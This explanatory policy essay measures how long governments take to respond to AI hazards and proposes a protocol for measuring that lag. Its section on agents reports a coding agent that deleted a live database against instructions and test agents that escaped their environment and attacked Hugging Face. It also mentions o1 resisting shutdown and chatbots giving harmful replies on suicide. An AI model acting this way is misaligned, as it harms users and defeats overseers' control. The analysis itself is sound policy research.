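EU law requires companies whose systems generate audio, images or video to mark the output as artificial, but the amendment postponed this duty to 2 December 2026, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. Marks that software can read will help platforms that scan uploads more than people who answer phone calls.

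**Sexual deepfakes** (malicious actors). In December 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos with freely available AI software. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to faked ones from July 2019. Congress made publishing such images a federal crime in May 2025, and since May 2026 online platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

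The EU has now banned the tools as well. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the amended AI Act forbids selling or using AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The same amendment also gave makers of hiring tools more time. A separate directive requires every member state to criminalise sharing such images by June 2027.

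**Companion chatbots and self-harm** (human-computer interaction). A Belgian newspaper reported in March 2023 that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Like Montague Murray's case of a single asbestos patient, this was a reason to look further and about equally strong as evidence. The man was in distress and might have died anyway.

New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and California since January 2026. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by talks with OpenAI after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Such talks don't end a lag, but a lawsuit by a state might, and Florida filed one in June 2026. It accuses OpenAI of marketing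 ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The EU has no rule specifically on chatbots and suicide, although since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways.

**Job loss** (socioeconomic harms) is the hardest of the seven hazards to give a start date. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that computers could replace workers in 47% of American jobs. In August 2025 Stanford economists found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other jobs. Other economists doubt that AI caused the fall. The safer start date is 2025, because the Stanford economists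 measured a change in employment, while the 2013 paper was a forecast.

Liu explains why the evidence comes slowly. A warehouse may use robots to move goods while its staff keep picking and packing. Employment statistics still show the same people in the same occupation, and the first signs of this change may be shorter hours or lower pay. In March 2025, New York State began asking firms that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, but this can't identify firms that simply stop hiring beginners.

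Since 2021, a European fund has been able to pay for retraining after large layoffs, including those caused by automation. It wasn't a response to AI in particular, and it usually helps only when at least 200 people lose their jobs together. Neither Europe nor the United States has yet addressed most of this hazard.

**Agents exceeding their authority** (AI system safety). In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. A year later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), researchers had warned of such incidents for years, but people often dismissed the predictions as hypothetical.

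California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards its own framework called for, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law, watchdog claims* (2026). OpenAI disputed the accusation. In the EU, duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and authorities gained the power to enforce them a year later.

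### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its 1872 public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then told investigators of more than 80.

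The complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

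California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and obey binding orders about its practices, and those orders would probably matter more than the fines.

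### The lags by start date and end point

A minus sign means the rule came before the start date. Laws are dated by the day they took effect unless the table gives another step.

| Hazard and start date | United States | European Union | Open in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tools, October 2018 | Illinois interview law, 1 year 3 months; New York City enforcement, 4 years 9 months; Illinois ban, 7 years 3 months | AI Act in force, 5 years 10 months | EU high-risk duties, due after 9 years 2 months |
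| Face-image scraping, January 2020 | Illinois consent law, −11 years; Clearview settlement, 2 years 4 months | Data protection law, −1 year 8 months; Italian fine, about 2 years; AI Act ban, 5 years | A US federal rule; Clearview's dispute with European authorities |
| Cloned-voice robocalls, January 2024 | FCC ruling, 18 days; $6 million fine, 8 months | Marking duty, 2 years 10 months | Whether US courts will follow the FCC's reading |
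| Sexual deepfakes, December 2017 | Virginia law, 1 year 7 months; federal crime, 7 years 5 months; removal duty, 8 years 5 months | Ban on the tools, 9 years | Criminal laws in all EU states, due June 2027 |
| Companion chatbots and self-harm, March 2023 | New York law, 2 years 7 months; California law, 2 years 9 months; Florida suit, 3 years 2 months | Ban on exploiting vulnerable people, 1 year 10 months | Florida's suit; an EU rule on suicide risk |
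| Job loss, August 2025 | None | Retraining fund, −4 years | Any rule aimed at AI's effect on jobs |
| Agents exceeding their authority, July 2025 | California law, 5 months; California suit, 1 year 4 months | Duties on general-purpose models, under 1 month; power to enforce them, 1 year | California's suit; a duty to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack |

The American column looks quicker partly because it includes single states and a city. New York City's audits, for example, did not help workers in Texas. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If only national rules are counted, the EU is ahead on hiring tools and face scraping, and the United States on robocalls and sexual deepfakes.

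### Does existing law already apply?

The FCC needed no new statute to act on cloned voices, and some lawyers think governments should usually respond to new technology this way, by applying existing law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that general laws on fraud, injury and contract already cover most of what people fear from AI. In Dickinson's view, special laws tend to favour large firms, which help to write them, and they go out of date because agencies find them hard to revise. If this is right, a lag measured to the first AI law includes years in which people already had legal protection.

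Some of the quickest responses support Dickinson. The shortest lag among the nine finished cases in the Governance Lag Index is 65 days, for a recall of Waymo's driverless cars after a near miss with a school bus. Failure-First attributes the speed to an identifiable incident, press attention and a regulator that already had authority over the product. The European amendment also fits the argument about special laws, since the EU had to postpone the duties before they applied to anyone.

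Hiring tools show the limits of relying on existing law. American law has banned sex discrimination at work since 1964 and age discrimination since 1967. In May 2022 the federal employment commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled for $365,000 in August 2023, a month after New York City began enforcing its new law. So the old law was applied to this hazard at almost the same time as the new one. The case was also easy because the software had fixed age limits. It is much harder for a rejected applicant to detect a bias that a tool has learned from past hiring decisions, as Amazon's did.

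The FCC was also lucky that the word "artificial," which Congress wrote into the law in 1991 with older machines in mind, happened to fit AI-generated voices. The ruling may not be secure, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of that law. A nuisance law from 1872 fits AI agents less well, and a judge may take years to decide whether it applies.

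Existing law also does little to get information before harm occurs. Smalley reports that the attorney general alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted documents. According to Mission Local, the independent investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. SB 53 was meant to fill this gap. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

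The objection is right that older laws can apply to a hazard even when no AI law does. But nearly all of these hazards have some older statute that bears on them, so if the lag ended when that statute took effect, almost every lag would be negative and the measure would be useless. A fairer end point is the first time an authority or court successfully applies the old law to the hazard. The lag is then 18 days for cloned voices, about two years for face scraping in Europe and almost five years for hiring tools.

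### Rules that came before the harm

SB 53 took effect more than six months before the attack on Hugging Face, so California's lag is negative when measured from that attack. This supports the claim that the state's legislators were early, but only weakly, because the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define the term the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater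 risk of catastrophe.

Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is debatable, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack hurt nobody physically and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report. They point out that officials often need the details a report is meant to supply before they can tell whether an incident meets these conditions.

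In August 2026 a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The emergency office said that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrow definition spares the office from many minor reports, but it also left the public dependent on OpenAI and Hugging Face to come forward about the country's first publicly disclosed AI cyberattack.

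SB 53 was somewhat relevant because it also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a developer that doesn't see an internal test as a catastrophic risk has little to put in the summary.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill might have helped, since it would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. But Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, and nobody can test how the bill would have worked. Opponents had called the dangers hypothetical, which was fair in 2024 because they hadn't happened yet, but that wasn't a good reason to ignore them.

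Other negative lags have the same weakness. Four of the 90 events in the Governance Lag Index had guidance before anyone documented the specific failure. Failure-First found that in each case the earlier framework was generic and did not anticipate the problem.

A negative lag deserves credit if the rule would have required somebody to act differently. Illinois's 2008 law on face scans meets this test because it required consent, which Clearview never asked for. The American aerosol ban also meets it, since it cut CFC releases seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. SB 53's reporting duty probably would not have required anyone to act differently in the Hugging Face attack.

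The sign of the lag also depends on the start date. SB 53 came about 18 years after Omohundro's paper but before any catastrophe of the size named in the law. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it. If California amends the law to cover incidents like the hack, the amendment will be the better end point, and the lag from July 2026 will be positive.

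## How could AI governance lag be measured fairly?

Researchers could measure AI governance lag more fairly by deciding how to pick and date the hazards before they look at any of them. A workable protocol has seven steps:

1. Choose a sampling frame, save a dated copy and draw cases from it at random.
2. Enter new warnings in a public register as they appear, before anyone knows which are right.
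3. Write down the evidence threshold before drawing the cases.
4. Have two people code each case separately, and publish how well they agree.
5. Give each start date as a range.
6. Record several end points for each hazard.
7. Keep false alarms in the count.

The first two steps cover different periods, and it makes sense to start them at the same time. A random draw from an existing list could produce results within a year or two, but the people dating those cases would already know how some of them ended. A register would avoid that problem but take years to produce a result.

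### Which list should the cases come from?

Three public lists cover a wide range of AI hazards. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe one of them, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. Many of these risks have not hurt anyone yet. The team left out documents that were not in English or that covered only one kind of risk or one industry, and did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Only 7% of the documents covered dangers from several AI systems interacting, so a simple random draw would rarely pick such a danger.

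Some entries would also make poor cases. The same word can cover separate hazards. For example, "privacy" can mean a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. One of the repository's categories, "governance failure", includes rules that fail to keep pace with AI. A study that drew this entry would be circular, because it would treat governance lag as one of the hazards for which it measures governance lag.

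Human editors compile the AI Incident Database from public submissions, mostly news articles. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm. Forecasts and laboratory demonstrations don't normally qualify, though editors can file a hazard that has not yet caused harm as an "issue". Under these rules, Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning about CFCs would not have been an incident. Atherton and McGregor also warn that the database over-represents rich countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and that missing records don't show that no incidents occurred.

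The third list comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to create a second entry for the same event.

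These extra entries can badly inflate a count. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, three individual cases remained.

| | MIT AI Risk Repository | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
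|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,725 risks | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 |
| Source | Published classifications | Public submissions, checked by editors | News, sorted by language models |
| Harm that has not happened yet | Included | Only as "issues" | Included as "hazards" |
| Main gaps | No severity or likelihood; English only | Harms that the press misses | Duplicates, trend stories and anything outside the news |

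The MIT repository is the best sampling frame of the three because it lists risks, and a governance lag can begin before anyone is hurt. After removing duplicates and entries that no government could regulate, researchers could draw three risks at random from each of its 24 subcategories, for 72 cases. Sampling each subcategory equally would help ensure that neglected subjects are represented, but any overall average would then need weights to correct for the equal sampling.

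The two incident lists would help researchers find dated evidence for each case. They are less useful for AI agents because neither requires editors to record how an agent's failure came about (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026).

### A register that keeps its mistakes

The American register of possible drug risks shows that an agency can publish warnings first and add the outcomes later. An AI version would need slightly more detail, with each entry giving the date, the kind of system, the harm, how the system is thought to cause it, and the evidence. Someone independent of both governments and AI developers should run it, since a government would seem to respond faster if the register left out warnings it had ignored.

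Nobody should be able to delete an entry from the register. If later evidence refutes a warning, the date and the reason should be added to its entry. Atherton and McGregor, by contrast, tell editors of the AI Incident Database that a record may need to be reclassified or removed if nobody can support the claim that AI was involved, for example after experts dispute that a video was a deepfake. Removing such records is sensible for a list of real harms, but a study of governance lag has to count these false alarms. Researchers could find the missing records by saving a copy of the database every few months and comparing the copies.

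### The threshold and the coders

A written threshold could read: "A public document names a kind of AI system, a harm, and how the system causes it, and reports either a repeatable test or a case outside testing." Omohundro's 2008 argument that machines would resist being turned off would not meet this threshold, but the December 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 model probably would. Applying a second, stricter threshold to the same cases would show how much the results depend on which threshold is used.

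Researchers should publish the threshold and the rest of their plan before they begin. Slattery and colleagues registered their plan for the MIT repository in April 2024 and later added two rules for excluding documents. They disclosed the change, and readers can check it against the registered version.

Two coders should then read the documents separately and decide which ones meet the threshold. The usual measure of their agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

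κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 documents, each decides that 20 meet the threshold, and they agree on 90. If each had picked 20 documents at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because both would have rejected most of the documents. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

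In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) show that this is practical on a large scale. They merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third list into 9,001 incidents, and wrote a codebook before coding began. One language model then coded the incidents, and a second checked a 10% sample. Agreement (kappa) was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but as low as 0.66 for who had deployed the system.

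Both models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so they could agree because they made the same mistakes. To partly address this, the researchers had a person code 100 incidents, and the main model agreed closely with that person (0.92). A study of lag has a further problem, because a language model's training data may include how a well-known hazard turned out. The model would then have the same hindsight as a historian, and blind coding would be just as hard to arrange.

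Basic kappa is also a poor measure of agreement on dates, because it treats a one-month disagreement the same as a ten-year one. Researchers should publish the typical gap between the two coders' dates as well.

### Start dates, end points and false alarms

The date in an incident database is often the wrong start date for a governance lag. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the day the harmful event happened, if they can find it. If a faulty system starts rejecting job applicants in January and a newspaper first reveals it in June, editors would enter January, but the lag starts in June. Each record also lists the publication dates of its sources, which are a better place to look for the start of the lag.

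Even the date of the event is often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues could date the start of the harm for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they analysed in detail. They used the database date for the other 865 and checked that their results held either way. A lag study can similarly run every calculation twice, once with the earliest defensible start dates and once with the latest. If a government looks quick in one and slow in the other, researchers can't tell which it was.

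For the end points, coders should record separately when a government passed a rule, when the rule took effect and when someone first enforced it. Ideally, the people dating the rules would not know the start dates, since the apparent length of the lag could influence them. A good starting point is the collection described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), which sorts more than 1,000 AI governance documents by the risks they cover and their legislative status. Coders would still have to check that each rule requires somebody to act differently.

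Calling a warning a false alarm needs its own evidence threshold, set in advance like the other one. Otherwise coders could call a warning refuted after one reassuring study, or leave it open indefinitely. Hansen and Tickner's standard of at least 67% confidence is a reasonable starting point.

### Open cases and competing outcomes

A simple average is a poor measure of AI governance lag because it badly handles warnings that are still unresolved when the study ends, of which there will be many, and warnings that reach a *competing outcome*. A competing outcome is an event that removes the reason for a rule, such as the warning being refuted or the product being withdrawn.

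Suppose a register holds ten warnings. Governments respond to three with regulation, after 1, 2 and 4 years. Scientists refute one after 3 years. The other six, issued at different times, are still open after 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5, 5 and 6 years.

The three regulated cases have an average lag of (1 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3, or 2.3 years. This average leaves out three warnings that have gone unregulated for at least five years. A four-year regulation rate of 3 out of 10, or 30%, is too pessimistic because it counts a warning issued 18 months ago as a failure, even though governments still have two and a half years to act on it.

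The *cumulative incidence* method uses each warning for as long as anyone has followed it. Each time a government regulates one, the researcher multiplies the share of warnings still open just beforehand by the fraction regulated at that moment, then adds the result to a running total.

| Year | Warnings still being followed | What happens | Regulated so far | Refuted so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
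| 1 | 10 | One regulated | 100% × 1/10 = 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | One regulated | 10% + (90% × 1/8) = 21.3% | 0% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 6 | One refuted | 21.3% | 78.8% × 1/6 = 13.1% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 4 | One regulated | 21.3% + (65.6% × 1/4) = 37.7% | 13.1% | 49.2% |

The number of warnings being followed falls from 10 to 8 between the first two rows because one warning has a rule and another has only 1.5 years of history. It falls again before years 3 and 4 for the same kinds of reasons.

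By this method, governments adopt rules in response to about 38% of warnings within four years. The median lag is the time by which half of all warnings have led to a rule. The share hasn't reached half, so there is no median yet, and a figure of "2.3 years" would describe only the quickest cases.

The refuted warning needs its own column. Counting it as an open case would raise the share regulated by year 4 from 38% to 41%, because the calculation would include it among the cases that a government might still regulate.

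A withdrawn product can be treated the same way, though researchers have to decide in advance what counts. When Amazon abandoned its biased recruiting tool, it ended the hazard from that tool but not from others like it. A developer also can't fully withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

The method assumes that recent warnings will fare much as older ones did. This could easily be wrong for AI, because governments may respond faster with practice, or people may start to issue weaker warnings once a register exists. With enough cases, researchers could test the assumption by comparing warnings from different years.

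### Years, model generations or people exposed?

Calendar years are the obvious unit for measuring lag, and the only one that allows a comparison with asbestos or lead. But a year of delay can matter much more for a technology that is spreading quickly. The lag for companion chatbots and self-harm ran from the Belgian newspaper report of March 2023 to California's law of January 2026, and it looks very different in other units.

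One alternative is to count model generations. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the month of the Belgian report, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. That makes two new generations during the lag, or one if only whole-number versions count.

Model names are only a rough guide to how the hazard changed. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's own figures that, until July 2025, ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable replies in about 60% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share fell to about 20% when GPT-5 came out and to 8% after an update that October that left the model's number unchanged. Any test result from early 2025 was badly out of date by the time California's law took effect.

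The other alternative is to count how many people were exposed to the hazard before the rule. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. California has about one in nine Americans, so its share over the two years would be roughly 1.8 million conversations, about 700,000 of them with a harmful reply.

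| Unit | Lag from March 2023 to January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2 years 9 months |
| Model generations (OpenAI) | 1 or 2 |
| Conversations in California about suicide or self-harm, 2024–2025 only | About 1.8 million |
| Harmful replies in those conversations | About 700,000 |

If the law had taken effect a year earlier, the lag would have been about a third shorter in calendar time, but three quarters fewer conversations would have taken place before it, because so many more people were using chatbots in 2025. Exposure, measured here as the number of conversations, is therefore the best unit for showing the consequences of a delay.

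It is also the least certain. The estimates assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT and that its users are typical. They also put weekly American users at 243 million by December 2025, which almost certainly counts many people more than once, since the country has about 340 million people. Some hazards also don't have a countable group of users. If an AI system could escape human control, for example, everyone might be exposed from the first day.

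A sensible compromise is to report every lag in years, add exposure where someone has measured it, and use model generations mainly to judge whether the evidence still applies.

### How could people misuse a lag score?

Ranking governments by their lag lets officials improve their government's rank without protecting anybody. A legislature could pass a vague law soon after each warning and never pay for inspectors.

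Something similar happened with company disclosures. American companies must list their main risks in filings to the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about cybersecurity used to correlate with later breaches. The link weakened after the Commission issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to list the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

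AI may be following the same pattern. The share of large American companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Yet in half of the 1,901 incidents, the company involved had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing.

A government can also improve its lag score by regulating something harmless. In the invented example, scientists refuted one warning at year 3. If governments had regulated it at that point instead, the share regulated by year 4 would rise from 38% to 51%, and there would now be a median lag of four years.

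Anyone who publishes a lag should also publish the share of refuted warnings that led to a rule. A government that regulates almost everything would have short lags but a high rate of needless rules, while one that regulates almost nothing would have long lags and few needless rules. People can reasonably disagree about which is worse, and a single combined score would hide how the two were weighed.

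A shorter lag is not always better, even when the hazard is real. The European Union's delay of its rules for AI hiring tools may make those rules work better if the technical standards turn out to be good, but it leaves job applicants with less protection in the meantime. Waiting makes most sense when officials expect to learn something soon and can undo any harm that happens first. The harm from CFCs could not be undone quickly, because they stay in the atmosphere for decades.

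Averages can also mislead because they give a trivial hazard the same weight as a deadly one. A government that deals with serious hazards in a year and leaves minor ones for ten could have a long average lag even though its priorities are sensible. Weighting each case by its likely harm would help, but the MIT repository has no severity ratings, so someone would have to produce them first.

### What if companies don't report?

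The companies that build and use AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Most of the rest reach incident databases through the press. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when developers keep incident reports internal, outsiders can't analyse what went wrong.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through to appear in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, only about 12% would get through all six. The real rates are unknown, and they are probably much lower for slow, widespread harms than for a dramatic crash.

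New reporting laws will be of limited help. When Casper and colleagues compared seven governments in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a law requiring AI incidents to be reported. California and New York have since passed narrow ones. Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

Missing reports make governments look quicker than they are, because a hazard that nobody has reported has no start date and never appears as an open case. They also make comparisons between countries unfair. A country with strict reporting will find its hazards earlier and register more of them, so its lags will seem longer than those of a country that doesn't search for hazards. One answer is to use the same start date for a hazard in every country, the date when good evidence of it was first published anywhere. Another is to follow Liu and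 record how often companies report and how late.

Researchers can also estimate how many incidents are missing from their records. If two lists of incidents are independent, their overlap shows roughly how complete they are. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 50, and 10 appear on both. The first list includes 10 of the second list's 50, or a fifth, so its 100 incidents are probably about a fifth of the total, which would be about 500. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on the same news coverage, so they overlap more than independent lists would. An estimate of the total based on them would be too low, but still better than assuming nothing is missing.

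### Are seventy cases enough?

Ten warnings are too few for a precise estimate. In the invented example, the best estimate was that regulation follows 38% of warnings within four years. The standard 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 8% to 69%. The AI sample is even smaller, with seven hazards whose lags are known, and it isn't random.

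If seventy warnings followed the same pattern, the interval would narrow to about 25% to 51%. That would be enough to reject the claim that governments deal with most AI hazards within two or three years, as well as the claim that they almost never act.

Seventy warnings would not be enough for finer comparisons. If researchers split them into two equal groups, such as warnings with and without a documented victim, the interval for each group would run from about 20% to 56%, so only a very large difference between the groups would be detectable. Testing the ten factors that might have shortened the environmental lags would take several hundred cases or a different design.

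One such design follows the same hazard through many countries or American states, and it worked fairly well for asbestos bans. But governments copy each other's AI laws, so fifty states with similar laws aren't fifty independent cases.

### Measuring enforcement and harm

A lag shows when a rule arrived but not whether anyone obeyed it. The simplest additional measure is the share of covered firms that an authority inspects each year. A better one compares what the authority finds with what an independent auditor finds. New York City's law on hiring tools does badly on this comparison because state auditors found far more possible breaches than the city had, although the law looks like one of the quicker responses when measured only by the date enforcement began.

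The most useful companion measure is the fall in harm, but incident counts track it poorly. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Stanford University's AI Index found 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, from 300 million to about 850 million, so harm per hour of use may well have fallen. Publicity also affects the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that people report more incidents when AI is in the news and will report fewer as AI becomes routine.

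Mengesha and colleagues therefore divide harm by exposure. In their chatbot example, conversations about suicide and self-harm grew faster than harmful replies, so the share of these conversations with a harmful reply fell from about 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Chatbots became safer to confide in, but more people received a harmful reply. A regulator needs the share to judge how safe the chatbots are and the number of people to judge the effect on the public.

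Mengesha and colleagues could not use the method to classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how many attempts they make and few people report failed ones. Even for chatbots, after allowing for errors in the estimates, they found only a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew.

A fall in harm also doesn't show that a rule caused it. Most of the improvement in ChatGPT's replies came between August and October 2025, before the New York and California laws took effect. OpenAI may have acted because it expected those laws, because a family had sued it, or because it would have fixed the problem anyway. Comparing states with and without a law would normally help separate these explanations. But developers usually offer the same chatbot everywhere, so a law that worked in California could protect people in Texas just as much,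 and the comparison would show no effect.
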